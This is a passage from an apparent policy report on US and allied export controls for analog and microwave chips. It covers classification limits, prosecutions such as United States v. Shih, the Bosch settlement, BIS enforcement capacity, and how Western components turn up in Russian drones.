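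The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies a.14 to chips that "perform or are programmable to perform" the listed functions, so it covers blank programmable chips. In September 2020, BIS accidentally published a version without the words about programming. Its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2018 Plenary Decisions Implementation* (2020), which corrected errors in six entries, restored the missing words twelve weeks later, along with the explanation of how to count a converter's bits. BIS said its policy had not changed, but an exporter who relied on the September text could have classified a blank chip differently.

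### Channels that take turns

A chip with two 12-bit channels at 300 MSPS each is below the 400 MSPS limit if the channels measure separate signals. If the maker specifies an interleaved mode, the channels count as one at 600 MSPS, which puts the chip on the control list. If the chip also processes the data, the limit is 1,000 MSPS, so the chip is not on the list.

An engineer can buy two chips that lack an interleaved mode and run them half a cycle apart, but it is hard to match their timing precisely. The moment the LB49 takes each measurement can vary between chips by about 150 trillionths of a second. With a 100-megahertz signal, that mismatch would reduce the pair to about four effective bits. To restore 11 bits, the engineer would have to align the chips to within about one trillionth of a second or correct the error in software.

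There is a technical reason to distinguish chips with a specified interleaved mode, because their maker has already done some of this work. But a skilled radar laboratory could do the same work, and the limit cannot prevent that.

### The intended product

For some parts, the exporter also has to know what the maker designed them for. A microwave chip specially designed for use in telecommunications, radar or cars has the same legal status as the product it was designed for. The eCFR has a similar rule for converters and several other types of chip if they are permanently programmed or designed for a specific function in other equipment.

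Physically identical amplifier chips could be classified differently depending on what the maker designed them for. A 6-watt chip for 8 to 12 gigahertz needs a license for nearly every country if it is sold as a catalog part. If the maker designed it specially for a weather radar, the exporter looks up the radar instead, and the main radar entry exempts weather radars. If the maker designed it specially for a military radar, it falls under the military electronics entry or the Munitions List.

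A transmit/receive module that meets the size and power formulas is on the control list even if its maker designed it for a weather radar.

A company that makes custom chips may not know what equipment they will go into. In that case, another paragraph of the list covers any custom chip that has more than 1,500 terminals, operates above 3 gigahertz or has extremely fast logic gates. A custom radio chip for 3.5 gigahertz, a common 5G frequency, would be on the list until its maker found out what equipment it was for.

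The frequency limits reflect assumptions about what the chips are for. The list covers every working amplifier chip for use between 31.8 and 37 gigahertz, but above 37 and up to 43.5 gigahertz it covers only those that deliver more than 1 watt and have a fractional bandwidth above 10 percent.

The physics changes very little at 37 gigahertz, but the frequencies below and above it have different users. International radio rules give radar and radionavigation a large share of the frequencies from 31.8 to 36 gigahertz. Air absorbs relatively little energy around 35 gigahertz, which suits small, precise radars such as the seekers in the Longbow Hellfire and PAC-3 missiles. The range from 37 to 43.5 gigahertz carries satellite downlinks and links between telephone masts, and in 2019 governments identified it for mobile broadband.

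An amplifier chip for an American 5G network might be rated for 37.5 to 40 gigahertz. Its 2.5-gigahertz bandwidth is about 6.5 percent of its center frequency of 38.75 gigahertz, so it is off the list at any power. If its data sheet instead listed 36.5 to 40 gigahertz, its range would overlap the lower band and the chip would be on the list at any power, unless the telecommunications note applied. A transistor that works at 37.5 gigahertz will almost certainly work at 36.5 too, and the maker decides which range to print.

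### Ratings and products at the limit

Makers also choose the speed and power ratings of these parts, and several products are rated exactly at an export-control limit. The ADC3648 and ADC3649 share a data sheet but run at 250 and 500 MSPS, so only the faster one exceeds the limits for 14-bit converters. One family of 16-bit converters from Texas Instruments ranges from 0.5 MSPS to 65 MSPS, the limit for 16-bit converters sold alone.

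Companies also advertise favorable export classifications. BIS raised the speed limits for converters in May 2011. In July, Linear Technology (2011), an American chipmaker that Analog Devices later bought, announced new classifications for converters running at up to exactly the new limits, 200 MSPS at 12 bits and 125 MSPS at 14 bits. The announcement's headline mentioned exports to China and Russia, and the company promised engineers products that could "compete freely on the world market".

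Chip makers do not always hold a converter's speed down to the export-control limit. The ADS4249 data sheet also dates from July 2011, when the limit for 14-bit converters was 125 MSPS. The chip ran at 250 MSPS, twice that limit, so Texas Instruments almost certainly did not choose that speed to avoid a license. The limit later rose to a speed at which 14-bit chips were already on sale. The data sheet for the 65 MSPS family gives no reason for its top speed, and 65 MSPS was a common converter speed long before it became the limit.

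Still, makers have some latitude in how they rate a chip. The maximum clock speed on a data sheet is the highest speed at which the maker guarantees the stated performance, and many chips run somewhat faster with more noise. An amplifier's output usually rises with its supply voltage, so a maker could rate a chip at 4.9 watts on a low supply even if it delivers 6 watts on a higher one. By contrast, Nvidia had to switch off arithmetic units to make the H20. BIS also requires an independent laboratory to test H200s bound for China, but the converter and amplifier entries require no such test.

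A product's name may not be enough to determine its export classification. In *ADS6142*, a Texas Instruments support thread, an employee asked a customer for the converter's full part number because some versions have a military temperature range, which changes the classification. The only difference visible to a buyer may be a few letters at the end of the part number.

### Why the process node is little help

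The accelerator rules can use the manufacturing process as a rough filter for digital logic. For analog chips, the same filter would often select the wrong products. A gallium nitride amplifier for an 8-to-12-gigahertz military radar may have features of 150 or 250 nanometers, which digital chipmakers moved beyond more than twenty years ago. A phone processor has far smaller features but plays no part in transmitting radar pulses. The RFSoC family uses a 16-nanometer process, but mainly because its digital logic benefits from it.

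Feature size does matter within a single technology. Shortening the gate of a gallium nitride transistor lets it amplify higher frequencies, and 150-nanometer versions can work up to about 40 gigahertz. But the frequency and power listed on the data sheet measure that advantage more directly, so a limit on feature size would add little.

### The case for numerical lists

Governments have nonetheless classified high-end analog parts by number for decades, and they keep the lists up to date. The United States revised 58 entries after a single round of Wassenaar changes, according to the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016). The Missile Technology Control Regime, a separate group of governments, also has an entry for ADCs, based on military design and technical characteristics. The Federation of American Scientists' *MTCR Handbook* lists ADC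 producers in only eight countries.

Officials can also fix a limit that misses something, as they did for wideband transistors in the Federal Register (2019). Until then, a transistor that delivered 6 watts at every frequency from 8.5 to 31.8 gigahertz was below the limit in every band it covered, because the lowest of those limits was 7 watts. It was below them even though a single part covering the whole range is especially useful for jamming.

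Accelerators have borderline cases too, but nobody argues that these make accelerator controls impossible. A CPU's status can depend on whether the exporter uses its base or boost clock speed, and a weaker graphics processor's status can depend on whether its maker markets it for data centers.

Makers already classify their analog products in bulk. Analog Devices' *Export & Import Classification Information* is a public search page that lists individual products' classifications down to the sub-paragraph. If checking a part took an engineer 15 minutes, a catalog of 40,000 parts would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of one person's work. A company the size of Texas Instruments could staff that, and software could do much of it.

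However, exporters remain responsible even when the maker gives them a classification. Analog Devices says its classifications are for information only, and Texas Instruments gives the same warning in another support thread, *ECCN for ADS54RF63*. Small firms may struggle to apply even a correct classification. In Texas Instruments' *ADS4249*, a customer who already knew the converter's classification asked what it meant in practice and whether there was a list of forbidden countries.

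An official ruling from BIS can settle the classification of one unusual chip. It would not work for whole catalogs, because a request normally covers no more than six items, so 40,000 parts would require nearly 7,000 requests. A ruling is also based on the current control list, so the next revision can make it out of date.

### Technical problems and problems of number

Most of the difficult cases above involve fast converters and powerful microwave chips, and they arise for technical reasons. Converter quality has several dimensions, a chip can combine several functions, and a radar amplifier can be identical to one in a telephone mast. These problems make the limits imprecise, but regulators can reduce some of them. For example, they could apply the same limit to a converter whether or not it shares a chip with a processor, or specify how much processing qualifies for the higher limit.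 Such products are relatively few, and specialists can debate each one.

The number of products seriously complicates the classification of ordinary amplifiers, regulators and clock chips. Each type would need its own measure. An operational amplifier has specifications for noise, speed, input error, supply current and several other properties, any of which may matter to a customer. CSET's study of accelerators covered about 900 products, far fewer than one large analog maker sells. Thousands of distributors and equipment makers resell analog parts or build them into other goods, and each would have to keep up with the limits.

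Even if companies can manage the number of parts, some military parts may be hard to distinguish from civil ones by performance. Numerical limits work for radar converters and amplifiers because many military users need more speed or power than most civil users. But a missile's voltage regulator may not need to be any better than the one in a factory robot, in which case no numerical limit would separate them.

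## What do criminal cases and company penalties show about enforcement?

To convict someone of exporting a chip without a license, American prosecutors must prove that the chip needed a license and that the defendant knew it. Both points are harder to prove for a microwave amplifier than for an AI accelerator. In one amplifier case, the courts took more than three years to settle the meaning of one word. In another, the government withdrew its classification before trial.

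Court records cover only the exports that somebody detected and a prosecutor chose to charge, so they are good evidence of where cases fail but not of how many controlled parts get through.

### A dispute over the word "rated"

Yi-Chi Shih, an electrical engineering professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, worked with a company in Chengdu on microwave amplifier chips (MMICs) for AVIC 607, a Chinese state-owned enterprise that develops weapons. The American chipmaker Cree made the chips and delivered four wafers in December 2013, according to Judge Andrew Hurwitz (2023), in *United States v. Shih*. After a 22-day trial, a jury convicted Shih in June 2019 on all 18 counts, including fraud, money laundering, and exporting the chips to China without a license.

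The export charge depended on two paragraphs of 3A001.b.2. In 2014 they covered MMICs with a fractional bandwidth above 10 percent that were "rated for operation" either between 6.8 and 16 gigahertz with an average output above 1 watt, or between 16 and 31.8 gigahertz with an average output above 0.8 watts. The prosecution had no evidence that anyone had tested the finished chips before they left the country. The designers had simulated them with Cree's software, and tests in China later matched the simulations.

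In April 2020 the trial judge acquitted Shih of the export charge for lack of a test confirming that the manufactured chip worked within its specified limits. Other entries on the control list use the phrase "designed or rated", so the judge reasoned that "rated" had to mean more than "designed". After hearing electrical engineers testify, the judge took it to mean that the chip had passed such a test. A related conspiracy conviction survived, but only because exporters generally have to file an electronic declaration for goods worth more than $2,500, even if the goods are EAR99.

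The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed the acquittal in July 2023. It cited dictionaries that define a rating as an estimate, or as the value a device is designed for, and accepted a little redundancy in the regulations. The trial judge's reading would have created what Hurwitz called a "gaping loophole", because anyone could have simulated a chip, exported it freely and tested it abroad. The court added that expert witnesses cannot settle the legal meaning of a regulation.

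Shih also argued that the ordinary meaning of "rated" made the rule too vague to enforce. The court replied that the list describes the controlled technology in detail and that prosecutors must prove, beyond a reasonable doubt, that the defendant knew the export needed a license. That requirement protects an exporter who honestly misreads a complicated entry, but it also means prosecutors have more to prove when the list is more complicated. The evidence against Shih included false answers on Cree's export questionnaire, and someone who thought the chips were unrestricted would have had little reason to give them.

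The defense also argued that the chips came out of fundamental research, which the regulations exempt. But the exemption covers published technology, such as designs and data. The appeals court held that a jury could reasonably treat the finished chips as commodities, since witnesses had described practical uses for them and Shih's business plans mentioned a specific customer.

The ruling may also limit makers' freedom to choose a convenient rating. If "rated" means "designed", a low figure on the data sheet might not protect the seller of a chip designed to exceed the limit. But the court was considering untested chips and did not decide that question.

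Shih first received 63 months in prison. Restoring the export conviction raised the recommended range from 46–57 months to 97–120, because federal sentencing guidelines treat the evasion of national security controls much more severely. The trial judge then imposed 85 months. Shih appealed again, arguing that the microwave limits are foreign policy controls because they come from the Wassenaar Arrangement. *United States v. Shih* (Hurwitz, 2024) rejected this argument because a limit can serve both purposes and BIS lists national security among the entry's reasons for control.

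That decision came almost 11 years after Cree delivered the wafers. The microwave limits have changed since the export, but the courts had to apply the ones in force at the time. By then China was also working on its own supply. The Justice Department says Shih was president of Chengdu GaStone, a company that was building an MMIC plant and that the Commerce Department put on the Entity List in 2014.

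### A classification the government withdrew

Haoyang Yu designed amplifier chips at Analog Devices, copied some of its design files and started his own company, Tricon, in 2017. Prosecutors charged him in 2019 with trade-secret offenses and, according to BIS, with illegally exporting chips. The Intercept's *Chipped Away* (2022) reports that the export charges depended on how one Tricon chip was classified. An industry expert hired by the defense found that similar chips, including the Analog Devices chip Yu had allegedly copied, normally needed no license. The expert also found that the government had issued the classification at the request of an agent who was already investigating Yu.

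The Commerce Department then reclassified the chip as not requiring a license, and prosecutors dropped the charges that depended on the license requirement. They added two export counts for sending chip designs to a foundry in Taiwan. According to The Intercept, other companies, including Analog Devices, had not always sought licenses for similar transfers. That history would make it harder to show that a small competitor knew it needed a license.

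The final indictment charged Yu with 21 counts. The trial judge dismissed a fraud count as too old and acquitted him of obtaining citizenship unlawfully. The jury acquitted him on 18 of the remaining 19 counts, including both export counts, and convicted him of possessing one stolen trade secret, the design file for an Analog Devices amplifier. He received six months in prison and a $55,000 fine, and had to pay nearly $200,000 toward his former employer's legal costs. In December 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction and rejected his claim that the government had singled him out because he came from China (*United States v. Haoyang Yu*, Judge Montecalvo, 2025).

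Juries don't give reasons, so the verdict does not establish whether the export counts failed over the classification, Yu's knowledge or something else. But some evidence suggested that he knew the rules and followed them. An undercover agent posing as a Jordanian buyer asked for a chip close to the control limits. Yu offered lower-frequency chips that he could export without a license, and gave up the sale when the agent insisted.

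### Converters and other chips for Russia

Prosecutors had more success against Arc Electronics, a Houston company that bought American microelectronics for export to Russia between 2008 and 2012. The parts included analog-to-digital converters and memory chips, according to FreightWaves' *Houston man found guilty of illegal electronics exports to Russia*. In October 2012 a grand jury indicted 11 people and two companies. Arc's founder, Alexander Fishenko, pleaded guilty in 2015 to all 19 counts against him, including illegally exporting controlled microelectronics and acting as an unregistered agent of the Russian government. He received ten years in prison and had to forfeit more than $500,000, the Justice Department announced.

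A jury convicted another defendant, Alexander Posobilov, on every count, and he received 135 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Exporter Of Microelectronics To Russian Military Sentenced To 135 Months In Prison*. Arc's business was also much larger than the exports in Shih's case. Its technology sales totaled over $30 million and went largely to Russian military entities, according to a Reuters report carried by UNIAN. A jury could probably infer knowledge more easily from four years of such sales than from a single shipment.

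A later defendant, Nikolay Goltsev of Montreal, was sentenced to 40 months in prison for conspiring to supply Russian companies with millions of dollars' worth of the types of electronics used in missiles and drones, according to the Justice Department's *Canadian National Sentenced to 40 Months for Multimillion-Dollar Export Control Scheme*.

### Penalties for parts that are on no list

In July 2026, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler listed the agency's landmark company settlements for Congress (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). Applied Materials settled over chipmaking equipment, and Cadence settled over chip-design software. Only the third settlement, with the German company Bosch, concerned parts close to ordinary analog chips.

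Between 2020 and 2024, Bosch sold Huawei about $72.4 million worth of motion and pressure sensors and some automotive software. The sensors combine a microscopic silicon structure with circuits that turn its movement into numbers, and phones and cars use them in huge quantities. Although the sensors are classified as EAR99, the Bureau of Industry and Security charged 109 violations in its *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026), because Huawei is on the Entity List and the foreign direct product rule applied.

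The rule applied to nine of the 11 sensor models because of a single type of machine, which deposits thin crystal layers on a wafer. Bosch used these machines in Germany to make the sensors' silicon structures. They came from a non-American supplier but were a direct product of American technology. The other two models contained a chip that a contract manufacturer had made with equipment of similar origin.

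A Bosch compliance employee confused this rule with the separate test for American parts inside foreign products. In August 2020 the employee told managers that sensors with less than 25 percent American content needed no license, as long as that content was not in certain controlled categories. Within weeks a company that packaged chips for Bosch warned that this was probably wrong, and a supplier of production equipment sent a similar warning in 2021. In 2023 a prospective manufacturer told Bosch about a $300 million penalty that BIS had imposed on Seagate, the disk-drive maker, for sales to Huawei. The shipments continued until September 2024.

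Bosch had more than 400,000 employees, but for most of this period its American export-control team consisted mainly of two people, one of whom worked on export controls only part-time. A smaller manufacturer could easily have made the same mistake.

The company eventually reported the violations itself. It agreed to pay $36.2 million, which BIS says is half the value of the sales, and the Justice Department declined to prosecute. By contrast, Applied Materials paid $252 million in a settlement announced in February 2026. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026), David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, called that the statutory maximum. Since the maximum is normally twice the value of the goods, the shipments were worth about $126 million.

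BIS could penalize Bosch without proving that anyone there knew the sales needed a license. It was enough that Bosch knew Huawei was the customer. The engineering firm Exyte also paid $1.5 million over EAR99 items that reached a listed Chinese chipmaker, according to Mondaq. Such penalties avoid the dispute over performance limits that took up much of Shih's case, although the Bosch case shows that it can also be difficult to determine whether a foreign-made part is under American jurisdiction.

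### How the accelerator cases differ

The largest accelerator case began in March 2026, when a grand jury in New York indicted three people, including a co-founder and board member of the American company Super Micro, over $2.5 billion of the company's servers. The indictment accuses them of conspiring to export the servers unlawfully to China through Southeast Asia, and they face up to 20 years in prison if convicted. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* calls this the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever.

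A Texas criminal complaint, supported by Commerce Department agent Tyler Fox's *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint* (2025), accuses one man of a conspiracy that began in November 2023. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced the case and a guilty plea by the owner of a Houston company, over at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. A separate Florida indictment alleges the export of 400 A100s.

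| Case | Goods | Value | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu | About 10,000 amplifier chips | $235,000 | All sales, legal or not |
| Arc Electronics | Converters, memory and other chips | Over $30 million | Sales, largely to Russian military entities |
| Bosch | Sensors and software | $72.4 million | Sales to Huawei without a license |
| Houston guilty plea | H100 and H200 accelerators | At least $160 million | Exports and attempted exports |
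| Super Micro indictment | AI servers | $2.5 billion | Alleged conspiracy |

Justice Department figures quoted in Security Boulevard's *Insider Risk* (2023) work out to less than $24 for each chip Yu had made. A typical MMIC sells for around $200, according to Montecalvo. An H100 or H200 costs very roughly $30,000.

The smallest quantity a buyer can use matters more to an investigator than the price. A radar with 1,000 antenna elements might need 1,000 amplifier chips, which would cost $200,000 at the typical price and fit in a small box. Reaching the limit in the new data-center rule would take about 760 H200s, which would cost about $23 million. A buyer of that many H200s also needs a building, a large power supply and technical support, all of which leave traces.

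Accelerators also pass through fewer companies than analog chips do. A few companies design accelerators, a limited number of server makers install them, and each unit usually has a serial number. Thousands of distributors resell analog chips, often by the reel, and the marking on the package typically identifies the model and production batch rather than the individual chip. The maker may be able to trace a batch to its first distributor but not to the final customer. Montecalvo compares a monolithic microwave integrated circuit (MMIC) to the tip of a pencil, saying it is about one pencil tip long and two wide, which leaves little room for a marking.

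But serial numbers help only if somebody checks them. If the Super Micro allegations are true, the scheme grew to $2.5 billion even though the machines were large, expensive and easy to identify.

The chips' classification is much less likely to be in dispute in these cases. An H200 has more than three times the TPP at which an accelerator needs a license for China, and anyone who trades in them has probably heard of the restrictions. A reseller of converters may sell two parts that share a data sheet when only one of them needs a license. Prosecutors can still prove knowledge through a defendant's lies, as they did with Shih, or through emails about licenses. Without such evidence, an exporter's claim to have misread the list is more believable for a converter than for an H200.

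Civil penalties are therefore better suited to many analog cases, and their maximums are high relative to the price of the parts. According to Peters, the maximum for each violation is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. A seller who illegally shipped $5,000 of amplifiers could in principle be fined about 75 times their value.

Peters wants Congress to raise these maximums, and notes that the limit under the arms-export regulations is about $1.2 million. Higher maximums might deter some sellers of cheap parts, but these sellers already risk far more than they could earn from one shipment, so the chance of detection probably matters more to them than the size of the penalty.

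### Staff, money and inspections

BIS's enforcement unit has 299 positions and a budget of $122 million for fiscal 2026, up from $87 million the year before. Kessler told Congress that its officials have more cases and leads than they can handle. The administration has asked for 669 positions and $301 million for fiscal 2027, and wants to raise the number of enforcement officials stationed abroad from 25 to 65.

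The request for the whole agency is $450 million, compared with the $235 million Congress approved for 2026, according to trade lawyer Olga Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026). The request includes 38 specialized engineers who would make licensing determinations and testify in criminal cases, the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes. More engineers might have spared prosecutors the reversal in Yu's case. The agency grew from 403 funded positions in 2013 to 585 in 2024 without a long-term plan for the staff it needs, according to the GAO, the auditing arm of Congress.

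BIS reported about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties for 2025, compared with $16 million in 2024. Indictments rose much less, from 112 to 162. A few large settlements account for much of the difference, and Cadence's $95 million made up nearly nine-tenths of the civil penalties in fiscal 2025.

The 65 convictions BIS counted that year also covered much more than chips. Early entries in its annual report concern guns sent to Mexico, aircraft parts for Venezuela, toxins for China and a stolen-vehicle operation. Investigators would have to divide their time between cases like these and cases involving analog parts.

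BIS also sends officers to buyers abroad to check whether goods are where they should be. It completed 1,840 of these end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, all but 54 of them after shipment. The latest published figures for China and Hong Kong are for fiscal 2024, when BIS counted 174 checks and 1,786,369 exports, or about one check for every 10,000 exports. These numbers come from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026).

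BIS chooses its checks based on risk, so the ratio of one in 10,000 does not measure the share of violations it catches. But the auditors also found that 99 of the 642 checks chosen for China and Hong Kong between fiscal 2020 and 2024 were still open in the agency's system. Officers had never carried out 23 of those, which concerned goods worth $1.75 million. In 13 other cases with unsatisfactory results, specialists had failed to add the Chinese companies to an internal watch list. BIS added them only after the audit.

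Visits also work better for servers than for analog chips. An officer can count the servers in a data center and compare their serial numbers with the invoice. A factory that bought 10,000 amplifiers may have soldered them into products it sold months earlier, in which case the officer has to rely on the factory's paperwork.

Specialists choose what to inspect by searching millions of shipping records, largely by hand and with spreadsheets, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which covers Russia and Belarus. One specialist looked at shipments from 12 months earlier, while another went back up to five years. Officers did 676 checks related to the two countries in fiscal 2022 and 2023. They found signs of a violation in 38 and could not complete 94, for instance because they could not find the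 company or the goods.

In the same two years, BIS opened 290 cases on exports to Russia or Belarus. It had closed only seven by the time the auditors examined the cases, and a case generally takes four to five years.

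## What happened when ordinary analog parts were barred from Russia?

BIS's backlog of Russian cases comes from the broadest attempt so far to keep ordinary analog chips out of a large economy. The United States and its allies now require licenses for chips going to Russia, whatever their speed, power or accuracy, and grant very few. Russian imports of the most sensitive goods fell by almost half in the first six months after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine but had nearly recovered by 2023. A drone that Ukraine shot down in August 2026 contained American timing chips with date codes from that March.

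### Control by customs code

The allies listed goods by HS code, the international customs number that traders already put on shipping documents, instead of setting performance limits. The first six digits mean the same thing in nearly every country. Heading 8542 covers integrated circuits, and 8542.33 covers amplifier chips, from a 50-cent operational amplifier to a microwave chip for a radar. Voltage regulators and separate data converters usually go under 8542.39, which covers integrated circuits that fit none of the other codes.

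When BIS puts a code on one of its Russia lists, everything with that code needs a license, even if it is otherwise EAR99. One rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added 522 codes for Russia and Belarus. This method avoids most of the classification problems of the numerical lists, because a customs officer can apply it without an engineer to count a converter's output bits or decide how much processing a chip does.

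The drawback is that a code covers the same part whether it goes into a missile or a washing machine. The allies accepted this for Russia because they wanted to weaken its industry as well as its army, which is the reason BIS gave for the 522 codes. The restrictions also cost chipmakers little because, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association, Russia bought less than 0.1 percent of the world's chips before the invasion.

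The first rules left out most ordinary amplifiers. From February 24, 2022, an exporter needed a license to send Russia any electronics on the Commerce Control List, including the anti-terrorism tier, and to send almost anything to the Russian military. A civilian buyer could still get an amplifier classified as EAR99, meaning it was not on the list, without a license. That August, *Russian weapons in Ukraine powered by hundreds of Western parts, report says* (2022), from the British defense think tank RUSI (Royal United Services Institute), noted that many of the foreign parts in Russian weapons were also used in household goods such as microwave ovens and were not under export controls. The campaign group B4Ukraine cites a Reuters review of Russian customs records that found more than 15,000 shipments of Western electronic components between the invasion and the end of May 2022, though some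 of these shipments were probably legal.

BIS tightened its rules again in February 2023 because investigators had found Iranian drones in Ukraine. It began to require licenses for a list of EAR99 goods bound for Iran and extended its Russian rules to the same goods, according to *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia’s War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Both sets of rules include a foreign direct product rule, so they also cover many chips made abroad.

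### Fifty codes in four tiers

Hundreds of codes are too many for a bank or a shipping company to watch closely. BIS, the European Union, Japan and Britain therefore agreed on a shorter list of the goods Russia most wants for its weapons. BIS singled out nine codes in May 2023. The list had 45 by September, according to the trade lawyers at Thompson Hine SmarTrade (2023), and everything on it needs a license for Russia and Belarus. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024) has 50 codes:

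| Tier | Codes | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | All integrated circuits: processors, memories, amplifiers and others |
| 2 | 5 | Communications and radio-navigation equipment, capacitors, other electrical parts |
| 3.A | 16 | Diodes, transistors, crystals, antennas, connectors, power converters |
| 3.B | 9 | Bearings, aircraft parts, optical and navigation instruments |
| 4.A | 11 | Equipment for making and testing electronics |
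| 4.B | 5 | Computer-controlled machine tools and their parts |

Analog chips are in Tier 1, and the separate transistors and diodes that surround them on a circuit board are in Tier 3.A. BIS reserves Tier 1 for goods that are critical to precision-guided weapons, that Russia does not make, and that few companies worldwide make. The last criterion fits advanced processors better than amplifiers, which dozens of companies make, including several in China.

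The list also helps exporters identify which sales to other countries deserve suspicion. The coalition against Russia has 39 members, according to *Exporting Commercial Goods*, guidance that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued jointly with four allied governments. In October 2023, BIS advised companies selling high-priority goods to buyers outside the coalition to get a signed certificate from the customer (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, 2023). The EU went further and required its exporters to ban resale to Russia in their contracts. A dishonest buyer will sign either document, but the signature can later help prove that the buyer knew the rules.

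Since the list reached 50 codes, governments have put more effort into naming companies. The EU's 19th sanctions package, in October 2025, tightened export restrictions on 45 more companies, 17 of them outside Russia, mostly in China and Hong Kong. It also added some electronic components and rangefinders to the EU's restricted goods. By August 2024, the United States had put more than 1,000 organizations in over 35 countries on the Entity List for their links to the Russian military. YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026) reports that the Entity List later went more than a year without additions, until November 25, 2026, when BIS added seven companies it accuses of diverting advanced computing chips.

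### What investigators find in wreckage

Much of the evidence on how well these controls work comes from weapons that crashed or that Ukrainian forces shot down. Investigators take the circuit boards apart and record the markings on each component. The best-known early study is RUSI's *Silicon Lifeline*, which covered 27 Russian systems, including cruise missiles, radios and electronic warfare equipment. Ukraine's military intelligence agency has since built a public online database. In NV's *Novel Russian jet-powered drones rely on Chinese, Taiwanese, U.S. components*, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, says officials record every part they recover from the new drones, along with its serial number.

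The American share has stayed near or above 70 percent in most of these counts. The first three rows below come from the Senate report. The last two come from *Russia's newest strike drones still depend on Western technology* (Shumlianskyi, 2026), an opinion article by a Ukrainian military journalist with access to the examination results.

| Count | Foreign components | From American companies |
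|---|---|---|
| RUSI, August 2022 | 450 | 318 (71%) |
| Kyiv School of Economics, June 2023 | 1,057 | About two-thirds |
| Ukraine's anti-corruption agency, February 2024 | 2,797 | 2,007 (72%) |
| One Geran-4 drone, August 2026 | 98 | 76 (78%) |
| One Geran-5 drone, September 2026 | 115 | 81 (70%) |

These counts sort components by company and country, not function, so they don't give an exact share for analog chips, but the makers' names are a rough guide. Analog Devices and Texas Instruments made nearly a quarter of the Western components in RUSI's study, according to a Reuters story in HeraldLIVE (2022). In a later analysis of nearly 2,500 components, Analog Devices made about 16 percent, Texas Instruments 15 percent, and AMD and Intel 5 percent each, Army Technology reports. The two largest American analog makers made about three times as many of these components as the two best-known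 processor makers.

That comparison overstates the analog share because Texas Instruments also makes processors, some of which investigators found on several circuit boards in both new drones. But it also leaves out companies that specialize in power parts, which understates the share. Shumlianskyi names Monolithic Power Systems, Onsemi and Vishay among the two drones' suppliers. The drones' American parts are in the flight computers, power distribution, navigation and engine controls.

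Investigators also had unusually good evidence of when the Geran-4's parts were made. Twelve had readable date codes, and *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* (Yurchenko, 2026) reports that seven were from 2026, three from 2025 and two from 2024. The newest were timing chips with markings consistent with those of CTS, an American company. A Vishay power diode had the code 2607, for the seventh week of 2026. A microcontroller from STMicroelectronics, a European company, was a week older and had markings from a Malaysian plant. Vishay told reporters that it had blocked all shipments to Russia in February 2022, and STMicroelectronics said it no longer operates there. Neither company explained how its parts ended up in the drone, and CTS did not reply.

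An American chip in a missile does not prove that anyone broke a sanctions rule, because the Russian manufacturer may have bought it legally years earlier, as Armada International's *Western Bits in Russian Kit* points out. A 2026 date code rules out old stock for that part. That code does not rule it out for the other 86 foreign parts in the Geran-4, though it would be strange if the 12 with readable dates were the only recent ones.

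Counterfeits are another problem. Dealers sometimes sand the markings off a cheap or used chip and print a better-known name on it, so a photograph of the package cannot establish who made the silicon inside. The maker could often tell by checking the batch number. The counts also depend on which weapons investigators can examine. They see only those that fell where Ukrainians could collect them, and a larger total may simply mean that they have opened more weapons. Ukrainian prosecutors have now cataloged more than 16,000 foreign components, according to YAC News, compared with RUSI's 450 in 2022, but this does not mean that Russia uses 35 times as many.

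Changes within one weapon model are more informative. The Geran-2, the older propeller-driven drone, once relied heavily on Western electronics. By May 2026, according to Shumlianskyi, 65 percent of the foreign electronics that investigators identified in it were Chinese.

### Import values

Customs records cover far more goods than wreckage does. The KSE Institute, a research center at the Kyiv School of Economics, used them to estimate Russia's imports of "battlefield goods", which it defines by HS code. According to its figures in the Senate report, these imports averaged $1.04 billion a month before the sanctions. They fell about 46 percent, to $565 million a month, in the six months after February 2022, then returned to roughly their old level over the next six months. From January to October 2023 they averaged $932 million a month, 10 percent below the pre-sanctions level.

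These figures are dollar values, so they don't separate changes in price from changes in quantity. If Russian buyers were paying 50 percent more for the same goods in 2023, their $932 million would have bought only what $621 million bought before, and the real decline would be 40 percent instead of 10. Economists at BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, estimated in 2025 that the prices of export-controlled goods from China rose by 87 percent for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024 and by 9 percent for buyers elsewhere, a premium of about 72 percent. Part of that premium may reflect a shift toward more expensive models, because a customs code groups cheap and expensive models together.

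The BOFIT estimate is an average across many kinds of goods, including machine tools and bearings, so it may be a poor guide to the price of an amplifier. Still, it is evidence that the controls imposed a cost even when the goods were Chinese and Chinese law did not prohibit the sale.

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics in 2022, so researchers depend on shipment records from commercial data sellers. Those records contain whatever the importer declared, and a trader can describe a reel of amplifiers as parts for household radios with few inspectors noticing. Russia also has a customs union with Belarus, Kazakhstan, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan, and goods that cross borders inside it need no customs declaration. Several of these countries are suspected transit routes, so Russian import records can miss the shipments researchers most need to trace.

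Another gap has grown as Chinese companies have begun to supply finished electronics. Shumlianskyi reports that a Chinese manufacturer builds the flight computers of both new drones specifically for the Russian factory at Alabuga. American companies made more than three-quarters of the electronic components in the Geran-4's computer, according to Militarnyi's *Geran-4's On-Board Computer* (2026). Such a computer enters Russia under the customs code for a computer or a navigation instrument, with China as its origin, so Russia's import totals under 8542.33 omit every amplifier on the board.

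### Routes through other countries

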